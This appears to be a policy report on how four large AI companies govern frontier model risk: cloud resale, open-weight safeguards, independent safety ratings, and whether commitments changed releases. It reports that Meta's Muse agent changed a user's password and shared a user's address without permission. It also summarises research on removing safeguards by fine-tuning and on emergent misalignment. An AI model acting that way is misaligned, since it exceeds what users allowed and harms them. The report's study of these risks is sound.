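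Microsoft says it has evaluated the models it sells directly, which include OpenAI's, under its general standards for responsible AI. It says partners' models, such as Claude, are "typically validated by providers themselves". This is reasonable for a catalogue of more than 1,900 models. Anthropic knows far more about Claude than Microsoft does. It has tested the model that cloud customers buy, and it publishes its own scaling policy and long safety reports.

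The gap is wider for models whose developers have published less. AWS itself sells Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Kimi, from Moonshot AI. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies, and neither developer was among them. Amazon's framework doesn't require AWS to test these models before selling them, though AWS may well do so. If Amazon built a model that could help a novice make a weapon, its rules would stop it from releasing the model without safeguards. Those rules wouldn't stop it from selling Qwen or Kimi if either had the same ability.

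AWS also lets customers fine-tune some of the models it resells on Bedrock, and it promises that the original developer won't have access to the fine-tuned version. This protects the customer's secrets, but it also prevents the developer from checking whether that version still refuses dangerous requests.

### What shared responsibility means

In April 2026 a customer asked on Microsoft's support forum for an official reference on Claude's position under Azure agreements. The moderator, replying in a thread started by Meyer (2026), called the arrangement "a shared-responsibility model between Microsoft and Anthropic". The phrase comes from cloud security, where the provider secures the data centre and the customer manages its own passwords and settings.

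A resold model involves a developer, a cloud provider and a customer. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and writes the usage policy. The cloud provider runs the servers and can cut off an account. Microsoft makes customers responsible for obeying the law, choosing a suitable model and taking appropriate measures against prohibited use. It turns on filters for hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content by default on the language models it hosts this way, but customers can turn them off.

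Someone is responsible for each task, but no one is clearly responsible for judging the arrangement as a whole. If Anthropic decides that a model is safe to release partly because its staff will review suspicious conversations, that conclusion holds on Bedrock only if someone reviews them there. AWS has changed its rules on this review at least twice in 2026.

In April, AWS used only automated checks for abuse on Bedrock, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* ruled out human review of prompts and answers. When Claude Fable 5 arrived in June, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic to use it. Anthropic kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that data from earlier Claude models on Bedrock had stayed inside AWS. By October, AWS was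 storing Fable 5 prompts and answers itself for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review conversations that the automated checks flag, and AWS doesn't share them with Anthropic. Some business customers are exempt from this storage until the end of the year.

The October arrangement is better for customers' privacy and still allows human review. But it leaves that review to a company that didn't train the model and may be slower to recognise a new method of misuse. If someone splits a suspicious project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, neither company might see enough of it to become concerned.

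For OpenAI's hosted models, AWS keeps only flagged conversations and checks them automatically. According to AWS, some developers require human review as a condition of selling through Bedrock. How closely misuse is monitored on Bedrock therefore depends on which model the customer picks, and a developer can impose its safety rules on a cloud provider if its model is popular enough.

Developers can also control who gets access. Microsoft lists Claude Mythos Preview as a restricted research preview, and Anthropic prioritizes access for defensive cybersecurity work. Restricting access is probably the best protection available in resale, because it applies before anyone has done any harm.

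### When anyone can download the model

In the last version of the case, the freight company downloads Llama 4 and runs it on its own computers. Meta supplies the model free of charge and "as is" under the Llama licence, and accepts no liability for what the model does, so the company can recover nothing from Meta. The company must also cover Meta against outsiders' claims that arise from its use of the model.

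Meta's acceptable use policy forbids hacking, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy. But ending the licence doesn't switch off the freight company's copy of the model. Only the freight company, or whoever rents it the computers, can do that. If an anonymous hacker had done the damage instead, the hospital might not have found anyone to sue except Meta.

When a cloud hosts their models, developers also tend to accept less liability for the open ones. In the Bedrock terms, the French developer Mistral limits what it owes a customer to four months' payments or €10,000, whichever is lower. For its open models, the limit is one month's payments or €1,000.

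Recent research suggests that the usual safeguards don't last once people have the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined defences that their inventors had presented as hard to remove, and found that small changes to the tests were enough to defeat these defences. The second *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026, also concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models.

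A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of their models' training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, whereas earlier defences had struggled to survive more than a few dozen. Filtering didn't make the models noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information from documents someone gave them. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 816 billion for Muse Spark Open, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

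Amazon has promised to remove unsafe training data and to train models that resist malicious fine-tuning. On this evidence, the first safeguard is more likely to remain effective after users download Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model.

A developer can also test how bad the worst case would be before releasing a model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version was weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level. The gpt-oss version was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI used the result to help justify the release. The test is good evidence about that model at the time, though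 an attacker with better methods might have got further.

### What openness gives people

Openness also prevents some harms beyond those Zuckerberg describes. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters. Access to the weights let the researchers study what had changed inside the models. Every developer that fine-tunes models benefits from knowing about the problem.

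Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance and cost 87 per cent less to run on average, yet accounted for only about a fifth of use. This cheaper alternative should make it harder for a few companies to raise prices or impose terms.

The Bedrock terms let Anthropic end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and suspend access if providing the service becomes much more expensive. After such notice, a hospital that had built its appointment system around Claude would have a month to replace it, whereas a hospital with its own copy of an open model could keep using that model. But the largest open models need powerful computers, which many organisations rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so open weights reduce dependence on the developer but often do little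 to reduce dependence on cloud providers.

### The same model, two different risks

All these release decisions depend on what a developer compares its model with. In an invented example, 200 people a year attempt a particular attack, and a company is about to release a model, Kestrel, that would give each of them a 1 per cent chance of success.

| Situation before Kestrel's release | Chance of success without Kestrel | Successful attacks a year without Kestrel | Successful attacks a year with Kestrel | Risk that Kestrel adds |
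|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model is available | 0.1% | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| A rival has released a similar model with weak safeguards | 0.9% | 1.8 | 2 | 0.2 |

Kestrel's marginal risk is nine times as high in the first row as in the second, although the model is the same and the public faces two successful attacks a year in both. In the second row, Kestrel's developer can truthfully say that it caused very little of the danger.

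The second row is also correct only if Kestrel's release doesn't lead more people to attempt the attack. If Kestrel were cheaper or easier to use than the rival and 50 more people made an attempt, there would be 2.5 successes a year and Kestrel would be adding 0.7. A developer that compares only the abilities of the two models would miss this increase.

When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability, it compares the model with others already available to the public. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it says "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Microsoft also compares its models with existing tools, including open-weight models. Another company's release of a capable model with few safeguards can therefore make it easier for Google DeepMind and Microsoft to approve their own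 releases.

The effect could be larger at Microsoft. Google makes the comparison only after deciding that a model has reached a dangerous level, so it still needs a safety case if that level is critical. Microsoft can make it while deciding how dangerous the model is, so a strong open model from Meta could in principle lower a Microsoft model's rating from "high" to "medium" and spare Microsoft the extra safeguards.

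There is a good case for judging risk this way. If Kestrel's developer held it back in the second situation, 1.8 of the two attacks would happen anyway, and everyone who wanted Kestrel for honest work would lose it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that critics of open models often fail to ask what an attacker could already do with a search engine. A developer who doesn't ask this could withhold a model because it provides information already available in a chemistry textbook.

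But the comparison is only valid on the day the developer makes it. Suppose the rival's model is hosted, and the rival fixes its safeguards a month later. If Kestrel is also hosted, its developer can tighten its safeguards too, but if Kestrel's weights are public, the two attacks a year continue and Kestrel now accounts for 1.8 of them. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore compare its model only with models that nobody can withdraw. Microsoft comes closer to this by naming open-weight models, while Google counts any publicly available model, including those whose developers can still fix them. Neither company appears to have a rule for reopening its decision if a rival's model is fixed.

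## What independent ratings measure and what they found

Since mid-2025, at least five outside groups have scored some or all of the four companies. Their rankings differ, mostly because they grade different things. Some consider only a company's written rules, while others also count its tests, research, lawsuits, or disclosures about how it built its models.

### Scores for the written frameworks

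SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, compares the companies' frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power handle risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, divided into four groups that count equally. The scores are based only on the frameworks, not on a survey. A criterion scored 0 per cent if the framework didn't mention it and 100 per cent if the framework handled it in an exemplary way, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers drafted the scores and two more checked them.

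| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The standard was deliberately demanding, but that only partly explains the low scores, because a company that copied its rivals' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

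The order of the four companies means very little. If only the last two groups of criteria counted, Microsoft would lead with 26.5 per cent, followed by Amazon with 22, Google DeepMind with 19.5 and Meta with 17.5. Meta did well on the first two groups largely because it published concrete disaster scenarios. Microsoft earned governance marks for naming the executives responsible for the risk and for subjecting its framework to internal audit.

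Amazon got 74 per cent for its security measures, the highest score of the twelve, because it described them in detail over nearly three pages. Meta got 10 per cent. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also praised Amazon's data-centre security in an earlier rapid review. It gave Amazon 58 per cent overall and took off marks because the company hadn't committed to outside audits.

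SaferAI's scores apply to the 2025 frameworks. Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs since.

### Scores for kept promises and disclosure

All four companies signed the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had done what they promised. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon each scored at least 60 per cent.

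That looks far better than SaferAI's marks, but the test was easier. The commitments were often so vague that it was unclear what would satisfy them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. The evidence was thinnest for the promise to protect model weights from theft. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

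The Transparency Index comes from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. They give a company one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100, which ranges from the sources of a model's training data to the rules on how customers may use it. Two researchers score each item separately, and they agreed 89 per cent of the time. For the December 2025 edition, Amazon, Google and Meta wrote their own reports, on Nova Premier, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 respectively. Microsoft declined to take part.

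Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and Meta 31. The average was 41, and IBM scored 95. Companies can earn points for disclosing things like how much water they used in training, so these aren't safety scores. Amazon did best of the three on the questions closest to safety. It scored 40 per cent on risks, while Google and Meta each scored 20 per cent. On safeguards built into the model, Amazon scored 60 per cent, Google 40 per cent and Meta zero.

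Amazon's score had fallen 2 points since 2024, Google's 6 and Meta's 29. The researchers had kept only nine of their 100 questions unchanged and made several of the others stricter, so the scores from the two years aren't directly comparable. But they scored every company on the same revised set, and Meta's score fell much further than Amazon's or Google's. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

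Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers of open-weight models higher on average than developers of closed ones. Among the open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 30. Zuckerberg argues that openness makes models safer because outsiders can examine them. Anyone can experiment on Llama 4's weights, but that doesn't tell them what data Meta trained it on or which safeguards Meta tried.

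### Grades that include conduct

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. Its fixed weights include 27 per cent for assessing risks, 21 per cent for preventing models from scheming against their developers, and 14 per cent for helping safety research. In July 2025 Google DeepMind scored 21 per cent, Meta 5 and Microsoft 3. Amazon wasn't on the list. Safety research contributed nearly 8 of Google DeepMind's 21 points and nearly 4 of Meta's 5. Without those points, Meta and Microsoft would both have scored less than 1 per cent.

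The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader still. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. It drew on company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Google DeepMind and Meta answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators within each domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

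The index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon. The institute chose companies based on their models' position on a public leaderboard, their continuing investment and their region, so leaving these two out does not reflect a judgment of their safety.

| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D | F |
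| Governance and accountability | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B- | D+ |
| **Overall, summer 2026** | **C (2.01)** | **D+ (1.32)** |
| Overall, winter 2025 | C | D |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The Independent reported that it received an F for existential safety in the winter edition. In April, Meta added loss of control to its rules, which the reviewers welcomed, but it still received another F in that category.

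In giving Meta a low mark for current harms, reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety and incidents with sexual companion chatbots, which have little to do with the disasters in Meta's framework. For governance, they criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from speaking ill of the company. These are good reasons to distrust a company, but the risk assessment grade is more relevant to whether Muse Spark could help a terrorist.

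One reviewer's complaint that Meta does not disclose its thresholds is hard to reconcile with the April version of its rules, which gives example scores for weapons, hacking and loss of control. Microsoft, Google and Amazon publish nothing comparable in their frameworks.

### Where the ratings agree and clash

| Rating | Microsoft | Meta | Google or Google DeepMind | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
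| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 3% | 5% | 21% | |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, August 2025 | At least 60% | At least 60% | At least 60% | At least 60% |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues), December 2025 | 18% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues), December 2025 | | 31 | 41 | 39 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | | D+ (1.32) | C (2.01) | |

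SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute put Meta about two-thirds of a letter grade behind. Most of this difference disappears when the comparison is limited to safety frameworks, where the institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Google DeepMind's lead in the institute's overall grades comes mainly from the other domains. The similar grades on safety frameworks don't independently confirm SaferAI's result, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain.

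SaferAI's own ranking has also reversed. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score in October 2024 and that Meta had since overtaken it. Meta had published a framework in the meantime, so some of the gain was real. But SaferAI had also gone from assessing all public documents, including research papers and reports on individual models, to assessing only frameworks, so it no longer counted the large amount of safety research that Google DeepMind publishes.

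The same effect is stronger for Microsoft, which was close to Google DeepMind when SaferAI rated its rules but far behind when AI Lab Watch looked for tests and research. Microsoft has described a fairly clear process but has published little about the results of applying it to an MAI model.

The raters agree that companies do poorly on loss of control. SaferAI found that measures against it were the weakest part of how companies treat risk, with a median score of 6 per cent. Existential safety was the weakest domain in the Future of Life Institute's index, where no company scored above a D+.

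### The charge about pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning their promises to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. One wrote that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute told the company to "reverse the backsliding". Reviewers also objected that developers now excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors don't follow similar ones, which encourages them all to relax their rules together.

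The criticism of Meta is partly right. Meta no longer explicitly requires a pause for an investigation, but it still allows further work on a critical model only with safeguards it has tested.

The case against Google DeepMind is harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues list five ways in which it weakened its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0, including making danger levels vaguer and removing the names of three oversight councils. None of the five concerns a pledge to pause. Still, they gave Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon no more than 25 per cent each for their commitments to stop when safeguards fall short, and gave Meta's 2025 wording 50 per cent. METR had credited Microsoft and Google DeepMind with having conditions for halting development. Both findings can be true, because a company can have such a condition and still leave itself plenty of room to decide that it hasn't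 been met.

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have answered the charge publicly. The closest thing to a defence is Demis Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause. According to the institute, he and other AI leaders would want rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. There is a serious argument for this condition, and METR proposed its escape clause for dangerous races for the same reason.

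The institute didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon, so it didn't accuse them of weakening their pledges, and Amazon had no pledge to weaken. Criticising companies for breaking promises is fair, but it gives them a reason to make fewer. Raters should therefore give companies some credit for being open about changes. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

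### How far to trust the scores

The Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence after the Gemini break-ins but before Google had heard of them. The reviewers therefore graded Google's record on safety incidents without knowing about the break-ins, and the grade could have been too high even if Google had been completely candid. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

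Scores based on documents can also reward good writing. Stelling and colleagues warn that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn marks for clear thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, which is a current concern with Amazon's. It could also fail to keep the commitments it earned marks for. Elon Musk's xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

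Companies can also raise their scores by talking to the raters. After companies responded to their first Transparency Index scores, the average rose by nearly 10 points, though their models hadn't changed. Some companies did disclose information to the public for the first time, and eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights from theft.

The raters have their own positions on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its fears. One of them is Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun about the coffee-fetching robot. The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its outlook. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly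 agree that it is safe, which Meta would be unlikely to sign while trying to build it. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's own survey.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers. Mistral has a point, since one indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which no open-weight developer can guarantee. But a lower mark on that indicator still reflects a real risk. The indicator will matter more for Meta in the next edition, because Meta released Muse Spark Open after this one.

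SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then ranked G42 third, above all four companies in this report. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Both groups disclose these ties, and Wan and colleagues add that the scores were final before Klyman moved and that a colleague reviewed his work.

Readers can also check SaferAI's judgement, because it published a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. The Future of Life Institute published its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or one of them was unusually harsh. If five people graded a domain and one changed a C to an F, the average would fall by 0.4, enough to lower the published grade by at least one step.

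## Whether safety commitments have changed release decisions

A safety commitment has changed a release decision if it led the company to delay, narrow, alter or cancel a release that would otherwise have gone ahead as planned, and the company lost something by doing so. The commitment can be a framework, a promise to a government or an agreement with another company.

A company gives up very little by holding back a model that isn't finished, so the delay is little evidence that its safety commitments changed the decision. The last part of the test is the hardest to check because outsiders seldom know what a company would have done without its rules.

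AI companies often delay or drop models for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Google planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but didn't, and in July said only that it was still testing the model, according to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026). Meta previewed a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in April 2025 but never released it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If either company had said it was holding its model back for safety, outsiders would have found that hard to disprove.

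### Meta's delay of Muse

Meta launched Muse, an agent that operates apps on a user's behalf, on 8 September 2026. On 15 September, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) mistakenly calls Muse a model.

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said the company had a version of its AI agent that it could have released by about April, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. When Meta's employees tried it, the agent sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites, and Meta spent months on its safety features. The wait also put Meta at a disadvantage, because a 14-person start-up called Instinct found an audience for its own agent in the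 meantime.

Three people with knowledge of an August meeting told the newspaper that Zuckerberg feared losing ground to Instinct and ended the delay, declaring Muse ready despite the risks. Two of them said that Wang and Nat Friedman, Meta's head of AI products, knew of a recent test in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. After the launch, Muse gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without asking. Meta disputes that pressure from Instinct drove the decision, and the three people are anonymous, so the evidence about Zuckerberg's motive is weaker than the evidence that the delay happened.

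The delay is also hard to connect to any commitment. Meta's scaling framework covers catastrophes such as biological attacks, and an agent that falls for a fake shop is far below its thresholds. In his post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in English, Zuckerberg gave commercial reasons for caution. He wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that labs face significant liability if their models cause harm. If those incentives are as strong as he believes, Meta would have delayed Muse even without a framework. The delay shows that Meta will hold back a faulty product for months, but not that its written rules made it do so.

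### Which weights Meta published

Meta's decision in April 2026 to keep Muse Spark's weights private fits its written rules much better. Meta had rated the unprotected model high risk for chemical and biological attacks, and most of the safeguards that lowered the rating wouldn't have survived a release of the weights. To publish the weights then, Meta would have needed a different argument that the risk was moderate or lower.

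Meta doesn't appear to have said that its rules forced the decision. Wang said only that the company planned to open later versions. Meta had also just spent heavily on a new team, and publishing the weights would have let competitors use the result for free. Meta could later charge for access if it kept the model on its own servers.

About six months later, on 15 October, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta may have solved the safety problem by then, or safety may never have been the main obstacle. Meta's framework requires a test before an open release, in which staff train a copy of the model in the dangerous subjects. The results could help show which explanation is right. If the April model would have failed the test and the October model passed it, the framework is probably why Meta released the weights in October and not in April.

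Meta released the weights of the smaller Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, while still keeping Spark's private. A company might open its weaker models first because it matches openness to danger, or because it wants a free small model to attract customers for a larger one. No public evidence shows that Meta's rules delayed or altered Glimmer. Publicity probably had more influence on the date, since the release came on the same day as Zuckerberg's letter praising openness.

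### Google's phased releases

Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for 13 days. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that on 30 September 2026 Google limited outside access to vetted cybersecurity experts to avoid misuse by hackers. On 13 October it opened the model to paying developers and businesses worldwide, and to some subscribers, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon with focus on coding* (2026).

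Google's framework probably affected the safeguards. Google added mitigations after finding it couldn't rule out that Argon, without them, would approach the critical levels for cyberattacks and for information about biological weapons, according to the safety report that thezvi quotes. Google planned to use testers' feedback to adjust the guardrails during the restricted period, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. But Google doesn't appear to have said which guardrails it changed before 13 October, so outsiders can't tell what the extra days achieved.

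The delay itself has several other possible explanations:

- **Government.** Google was taking part in a voluntary US process that gives officials early access to new models. In June, Washington had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models. The Indian Express thinks Google wanted to avoid a similar standoff.
- **Sales.** The vetted experts came from Google's Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes this as a service for Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, so the first users were also valuable customers.
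- **Competition.** After the missing Gemini 3.5 Pro, an early announcement let Google show that it had a new flagship before it was ready to sell one.

It is also unclear whether Google's safety commitments delayed Argon's release. Google gave no date for general release when it announced the model (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Nobody outside the company knows whether Argon would otherwise have gone on sale on 30 September or whether 13 October was always the plan. The restriction also didn't apply to Google's own staff, thousands of whom were already working with Argon, according to Mynavi News.

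In July, Google had given a similar reason for its handling of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model. Quartz (2026) reported that two Google security leaders said they had taken an "intentional approach" to deployment because the technology could help attackers as well as defenders. Google probably gave up little by focusing on security teams, since they were already the model's natural customers.

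When Google announced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 20 May 2025, it said it was taking extra time to run more frontier safety evaluations and consult safety experts, and would let trusted testers try the model first. Subscribers got it on 1 August, 73 days later. By then the model had reached the alert threshold for weapons, and Google had added safeguards. This case attracted less attention than Muse but is more convincing, because Google gave its reason at the start of the delay and its framework called for a response to the alert.

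Even so, safety may not explain the whole 73-day wait. Google kept improving Deep Think during that time, and the model used so much computing power that Google limited subscribers to a fixed number of prompts a day. The framework is a likelier explanation for the added safeguards than for the wait. The same goes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reached the alert threshold for hacking and, according to ConductAtlas, still has mitigations in place.

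### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety information about its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's testing and limits. When Fortune (2025) reported the omission on 9 April, Google wouldn't say directly whether it had given the model to US or UK government evaluators. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety later.

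Google published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

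Google's defence was that it had released only an experimental version. But within days anyone could use this version free of charge in the Gemini app, so the public was exposed to whatever risks the model had. The defence would be reasonable for a trial with a few hundred testers.

Google released the model three weeks before publishing its model card, which is strong evidence that the promise to publish didn't delay the release. It isn't evidence that Google skipped the tests, since a company can finish testing and still be slow to write up the results. Competition is the most likely reason Google didn't wait for the card, because waiting would have given rivals three more weeks.

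Google seems to have become more punctual in publishing model cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Argon's card 13 October 2026, the day of the model's general release. But the page shows when Google last updated each card, so it doesn't establish when the first version came out. The date it gives for Gemini 2.5 Pro's card is 27 June 2025, more than two months after Google published the original card.

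### Microsoft's skipped approval and its review counts

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI, which was supposed to approve such deployments first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had.

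Microsoft's confirmation that the test went ahead without approval is strong evidence, because a company rarely gains from such an admission. Some staff may not have considered a small trial a release. Microsoft was also hurrying to put an AI chatbot in Bing, which it did in February 2023. However, the test took place more than two years before Microsoft wrote its frontier framework.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 internal reviews of "Sensitive Uses" from July 2025 to June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Microsoft reviews a project this way if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30 per cent of the latest cases involved agents or similar automation. Nearly 30 per cent were custom projects for customers, so Microsoft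 might lose a contract if reviewers refused one.

Neither the report nor Microsoft's summary of it, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), appears to give the number of projects that reviewers refused. Without that number, the 450 reviews show that Microsoft reviews many projects, but not whether it stops any. If reviewers refused one project in ten, they stopped about 45 in a year, which would be a serious constraint on the business. If they refused none, the reviews might still have been useful, because staff may fix a project during the review or never submit an idea they expect to fail. Microsoft could clear this up without naming any product by publishing how many projects it approved unchanged, approved with changes, and refused.

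The company also handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features that year, or almost ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the system directs them to the relevant requirements. This is an efficient way to apply ordinary rules to many products, but at that rate most of the reviews can't have been very deep.

The report does include one case in which a safeguard made a product less useful. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025, Microsoft found that the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, such as a request for people jumping on a trampoline. Microsoft made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless requests. The company's standards probably contributed to this decision, but laws against child abuse imagery and fear of a scandal would also have given it reason to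 make the change.

The report presents the launch of MAI-Thinking-1 as another careful release. Microsoft first offered the model privately to selected customers, then opened a public preview in August 2026. Software companies often stage releases this way to find bugs and avoid overloading their servers, and Microsoft gives no example of a safety problem that kept the model private for longer. It is therefore unclear whether safety concerns shaped this release or that of Microsoft's cybersecurity model, which also went first to a small group of customers in November.

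The clearest case at Microsoft involves facial analysis tools rather than frontier models. In June 2022 the company said it would retire tools that claimed to infer people's emotions, age and gender, because they didn't meet its Responsible AI Standard. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the tools. Microsoft was also under outside pressure, since critics had attacked this kind of software for years and European lawmakers were considering limits on it, but it cited its own standard when withdrawing a product that customers were already using.

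### Amazon's unbroken run of releases

Amazon doesn't appear to have ever announced that it delayed, restricted or cancelled a model for safety reasons. It had promised Nova Premier for early 2025 and made it generally available on 30 April. In December 2025 it made Nova 2 Lite generally available but offered the stronger Nova 2 Pro only as a preview. It gave no safety reason for the difference, and cloud companies routinely preview unfinished products.

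Amazon's assessors had put both Premier and Lite below all three of its thresholds, so the framework didn't require Amazon to hold either back. The releases are therefore no evidence of how Amazon would treat a model that crossed a threshold.

Amazon's testing did lead to one change. After the study of radiological attack plans, the company added stronger filters and monitoring to Lite. The framework did not strictly require this, because Lite was below the threshold. The change cost Amazon fairly little, since it could still sell the model.

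The later cuts to the Nova range that eWeek reported coincided with job losses, which suggests the reason was money or quality. There is also no public evidence that the framework altered the release of Ergo's weights in December 2026.

### How strong each case is

| Case | Date | Company's stated reason | Other explanations | Did a safety commitment change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft retires facial analysis tools | June 2022 | Its Responsible AI Standard | Public criticism, expected law | Yes. Strong evidence, but not a frontier model |
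| Microsoft tests GPT-4 in Bing | Late 2022 | None known for going ahead without approval | Hurry to launch a chatbot | No. Strong evidence |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card | March to April 2025 | The version was experimental | Competition | No. Strong evidence |
| Amazon releases Nova Premier | April 2025 | The model was below every threshold | Low capability | The framework didn't require a change |
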